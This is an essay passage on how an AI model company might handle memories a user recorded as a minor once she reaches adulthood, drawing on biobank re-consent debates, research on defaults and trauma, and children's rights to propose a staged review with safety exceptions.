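Research biobanks, which store blood, tissue and medical data for future studies, face a closer version of the problem. A parent consents to a child's enrolment, and the biobank still holds the samples when the child becomes an adult. Many biobanks then seek "re-consent". *When Children Become Adults* objects to the term because the child never legally consented. The same objection applies to a girl whose father turned on her assistant's memory.

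People who are asked at 18 often don't answer. *An Update From the Pediatric Proton Consortium Registry* (Hess, Indelicato and colleagues, 2018) describes a registry of children who had received proton therapy, a form of radiation treatment, mostly for cancer. Of 28 participants who had turned 18, six agreed to stay, two declined and 20 did not respond. The registry had been removing people who didn't respond, but then changed the rule to keep them enrolled.

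With those 28 people, removal for silence keeps six in the registry and enrolment by silence keeps 26. The numbers are small, but nobody's preference changed between the two rules. In general, if a share *s* never answers and a share *k* of the others wants to keep the record, then

retained if silence means keep = *s* + (1 − *s*)*k*

retained if silence means delete = (1 − *s*)*k*

The difference is *s*, whatever people want. Here it was 20 out of 28, or 71%.

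Ethicists disagree about what a biobank should do with samples from people who enrolled as children and never respond when asked for consent as adults. *Adolescent Assent and Reconsent for Biobanking* (Kasperbauer and Halverson, 2021) reviews the debate. Kyle Brothers and colleagues think researchers should normally try to ask but have no strict duty to. Jane Hartsock and colleagues would let a biobank keep the samples of someone who enrolled after age 12 if three attempts to reach them fail, but would require explicit consent from anyone who enrolled younger. In 2015 the US government proposed rules that would have required biobanks to ask for consent and to destroy the samples of anyone who never gave it. It dropped these requirements, largely because researchers said that finding everyone was impractical.

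*Re-consent practices in biobanks in Japan* found that about 70% of the people involved in biobanks thought re-consent was necessary, but only 25% of the biobanks sought it. According to *Ethical and deontological aspects of pediatric biobanks*, Italy's data protection authority wants researchers to try to obtain re-consent but allows exceptions when the effort would be disproportionate.

Of 211 adolescents in British Columbia, 55% said it was important to ask for consent again at adulthood, but 54% would let a biobank keep using samples if it couldn't reach the person. In another study that Kasperbauer and Halverson describe, 15- to 17-year-olds thought asking again mattered most for those who had enrolled between 8 and 12, who might have disagreed with their parents or forgotten enrolling. Most of 30 Australian adults who had given samples to a cancer biobank as children no longer remembered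 doing so, and 18 of them still wanted the biobank to ask.

The case for asking is stronger with an assistant than with a biobank, for two reasons. Biobanks lose people's addresses, whereas a company can ask the woman the next time she opens the app. A stored sample may also help other patients, which is the main reason to keep it when the donor doesn't reply, but her remarks about her father help nobody else.

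### If she does nothing

Research on defaults in other fields suggests that many users will keep whatever the company chooses. In 2001 the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among employees hired shortly before the change, who had to sign up. In 2019 Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults and found a considerable average effect, though it varied widely and was sometimes absent.

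Biobanks already use rules that resemble the four defaults an AI company could adopt:

| Default | A similar rule at a biobank | If the woman never answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Vanderbilt's BioVU keeps samples unless the parent or the adult withdraws them | Old remarks go on shaping her answers |
| Delete everything | The proton registry at first removed people who didn't answer | The allergy and her account of her uncle are gone for good |
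| Bar from use until she reviews it | Boston Children's Hospital allows no new research on the samples | The assistant stops using old remarks, but the company still holds them |
| Sort by kind | One US site discards the samples of children enrolled before 13, and follows the teenagers' own earlier choice for the rest | Each disclosure's fate depends on how the software labels it |

The biobank in the last row sorts people by their recorded age at enrolment. An AI company would have to sort remarks by meaning, and people disagree about how serious a remark is. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports how parents and specialists in developmental psychology judged real chats between young people and AI companions. Parents tended to treat a single mention of suicide as high risk, whereas the specialists looked for repeated references over time. Software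 built on the parents' judgment would classify more of a child's remarks as serious than software built on the specialists' judgment.

Barring everything from use is the best of the four options, since she can undo it whenever she likes and it takes effect even if she ignores every message. But if she never responds, her record could stay exposed on the company's servers indefinitely. The bar therefore needs an end date, as well as an exception for the allergy. Both require some sorting, but much less than a default that sorts everything on her 18th birthday.

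A company could avoid setting a default by making her choose. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein tested this in a 2003 online experiment on organ donation. 42% of people agreed to be donors when they had to opt in, 82% when they had to opt out, and 79% when they had to choose with no default. Requiring a choice may therefore reveal a preference that an opt-in rule hides. But a woman who opens ChatGPT for help with a job application should not have to decide what happens to her conversation about her uncle before she can type. She would probably pick an answer just to get past the question.

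The wording of the choice would matter too. "Keep my personalized experience" and "Let the assistant use what I said as a child" describe the same option, but a company that benefits from a long memory has a reason to prefer the first.

### Her choice or a rule

Biobank ethicists mostly want the adult to decide, because she is the first person with full legal authority over material that someone else agreed to store. Kasperbauer and Halverson cite interviews in 16 countries in which adolescents with rare diseases described not being asked as a breach of the agreement they had made.

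Legislators who restricted memory for minors in California and New York relied on rules instead, as do reformers who want courts to seal juvenile records without a petition. Their best argument is that when people have to apply, few do, as happened with clearing old convictions in Michigan. If a young adult has to remember what she typed, find the setting and spend an evening on it, the right will mostly help people who are organized and not very upset.

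The two sides are partly answering different questions. A rule can determine whether the assistant uses the old disclosures, since a wrong answer would do her little harm and she can reverse it. The decision whether to keep the record is harder to reverse and depends on things only she knows, such as whether her father was violent, so she should make it if she is willing to.

Asking users to decide what happens to things they said as children can itself hurt them. In December 2014 Facebook promoted its Year in Review feature to the web designer Eric Meyer by showing him a picture of his daughter, who had died that year, surrounded by cartoon party-goers. He called it "inadvertent algorithmic cruelty". A list of saved memories could similarly hurt a woman who opened it to change a setting.

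Research on trauma is more reassuring. In 2015, Anna Jaffe and colleagues combined results from 70 samples and reported that researchers' questions about traumatic events caused participants some immediate distress, but that they generally found the experience worthwhile and seldom regretted it. People with a history of trauma or post-traumatic stress were more distressed. All had volunteered knowing the subject, and a researcher was often present. Rereading one's own words alone could be worse, and nobody seems to have studied it.

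This is a strong reason to keep the content out of the notice and to let her delete or keep a group of records without reading them. It is a weak reason not to tell her that the records exist, because she may come across them anyway when the assistant brings one up.

### Passing control before 18

The abrupt change at 18 is a legal convenience. Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, parents should guide a child in a way that fits her "evolving capacities". The committee that oversees the treaty said in 2009 that as a child understands more, parents should move from directing her to reminding and advising her, and later to discussing things as equals. In its 2021 comment on the digital environment, the committee asked governments to ensure that children and their parents can easily see stored data, and have it deleted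 if a company holds it unlawfully or unnecessarily.

Decent evidence suggests that teenagers could manage this. In a study cited by Kasperbauer and Halverson, Kyle McGregor and Mary Ott tested how well people aged 12 to 24 understood a decision about joining a biobank. They found no significant difference by age after adjusting for health literacy and affluence. Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested more than 5,000 people in 11 countries and reported in 2019 that reasoning in calm conditions reached adult levels at about 16, while self-restraint kept developing past 18.

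Memory controls suit teenagers fairly well because they can be used when calm. A girl venting anger at her father at midnight is in the condition where teenagers decide worst, but she may choose about as sensibly as an adult when she goes through her settings on a Sunday afternoon. Parents are a bigger obstacle than her reasoning, because in consent discussions for genetics research they tend to dominate while the adolescent asks about practical details. Geisinger, an American health system, gives 15- to 17-year-olds their own form, on which they can answer differently from their parents.

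A company could let her see and delete the assistant's memories of her starting when she is 13, and end her parents' control of the memory setting when she turns 16. It could also copy the checkbox used by the US biobank site in the table and ask her, before she turns 18, what should happen to her records if she never replies as an adult. Her answer at 17 would be a better guide than the company's guess.

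If users get control before 18, a 15-year-old could delete the conversation about her uncle because her family pressed her to take back what she said. A 30-day delay before a deletion becomes final would give her time to reconsider, but it wouldn't help if the pressure lasted longer. Requiring a parent's permission would be worse, since the parent may be the one applying the pressure.

### A review, step by step

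Here is one way to combine these parts. No experiment supports the particular ages, and a company could reasonably choose others.

1. On her 18th birthday, the assistant stops using anything she said before that day, except for a short published list of facts that prevent physical harm.
2. Some weeks later the company tells her, and nobody else, that it holds records from her childhood, that the assistant isn't using them, and that she can review them now, later or never. The message names no topics.
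3. If she opens the review, she signs in again and sees headings with the number of records under each, but no quotations. For each heading she can allow use, keep it closed, take a signed copy or delete it. Reading the words takes a further step.
4. A deletion hides the records at once and becomes final after 30 days.
5. If she doesn't answer, the company asks again at 19 and 21. At 25 it sends a last notice and deletes whatever she hasn't reviewed, apart from the facts on the safety list and possible reports of abuse. If she stated a preference before 18, the company follows that instead.

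The assistant keeps using the record of her penicillin allergy unless she removes it. If she opens the review, she can confirm the allergy, or remove it if a test has since cleared her. If she ignores every message, the assistant still warns her about amoxicillin when she asks about her abscess.

Once the user turns 18, the assistant can't use her remark about skipping meals unless she allows it. She might allow it only for questions about her health. If she never answers a notice, the company deletes the remark when she turns 25.

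Her 21 complaints about her father appear under "Family", and she can delete them all without reading any. Deleting them unread will suit most people who once had a bad year at home, but it would be a mistake for someone whose father hit her and who has forgotten how much she wrote down at the time. The screen should therefore show every user the same notice that old conversations can serve as evidence and that they can save a copy before deleting them.

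The conversation about her uncle must not disappear along with the family quarrels. The software files anything that might be a report of abuse, including doubtful cases, under a separate heading with a neutral name, such as "Closed conversations". She can encrypt it with her own key, delete it or leave it alone. If she has never answered by 25, the company encrypts it with a key split between itself and a survivors' charity. The two could together open it for her at 40, but they would have to confirm that she is the person who wrote it, perhaps long after she has lost the phone number and email address on the account. If at 14 she had only hinted at what he did, the software might file the hint under "Family", and the company would delete it with everything else.
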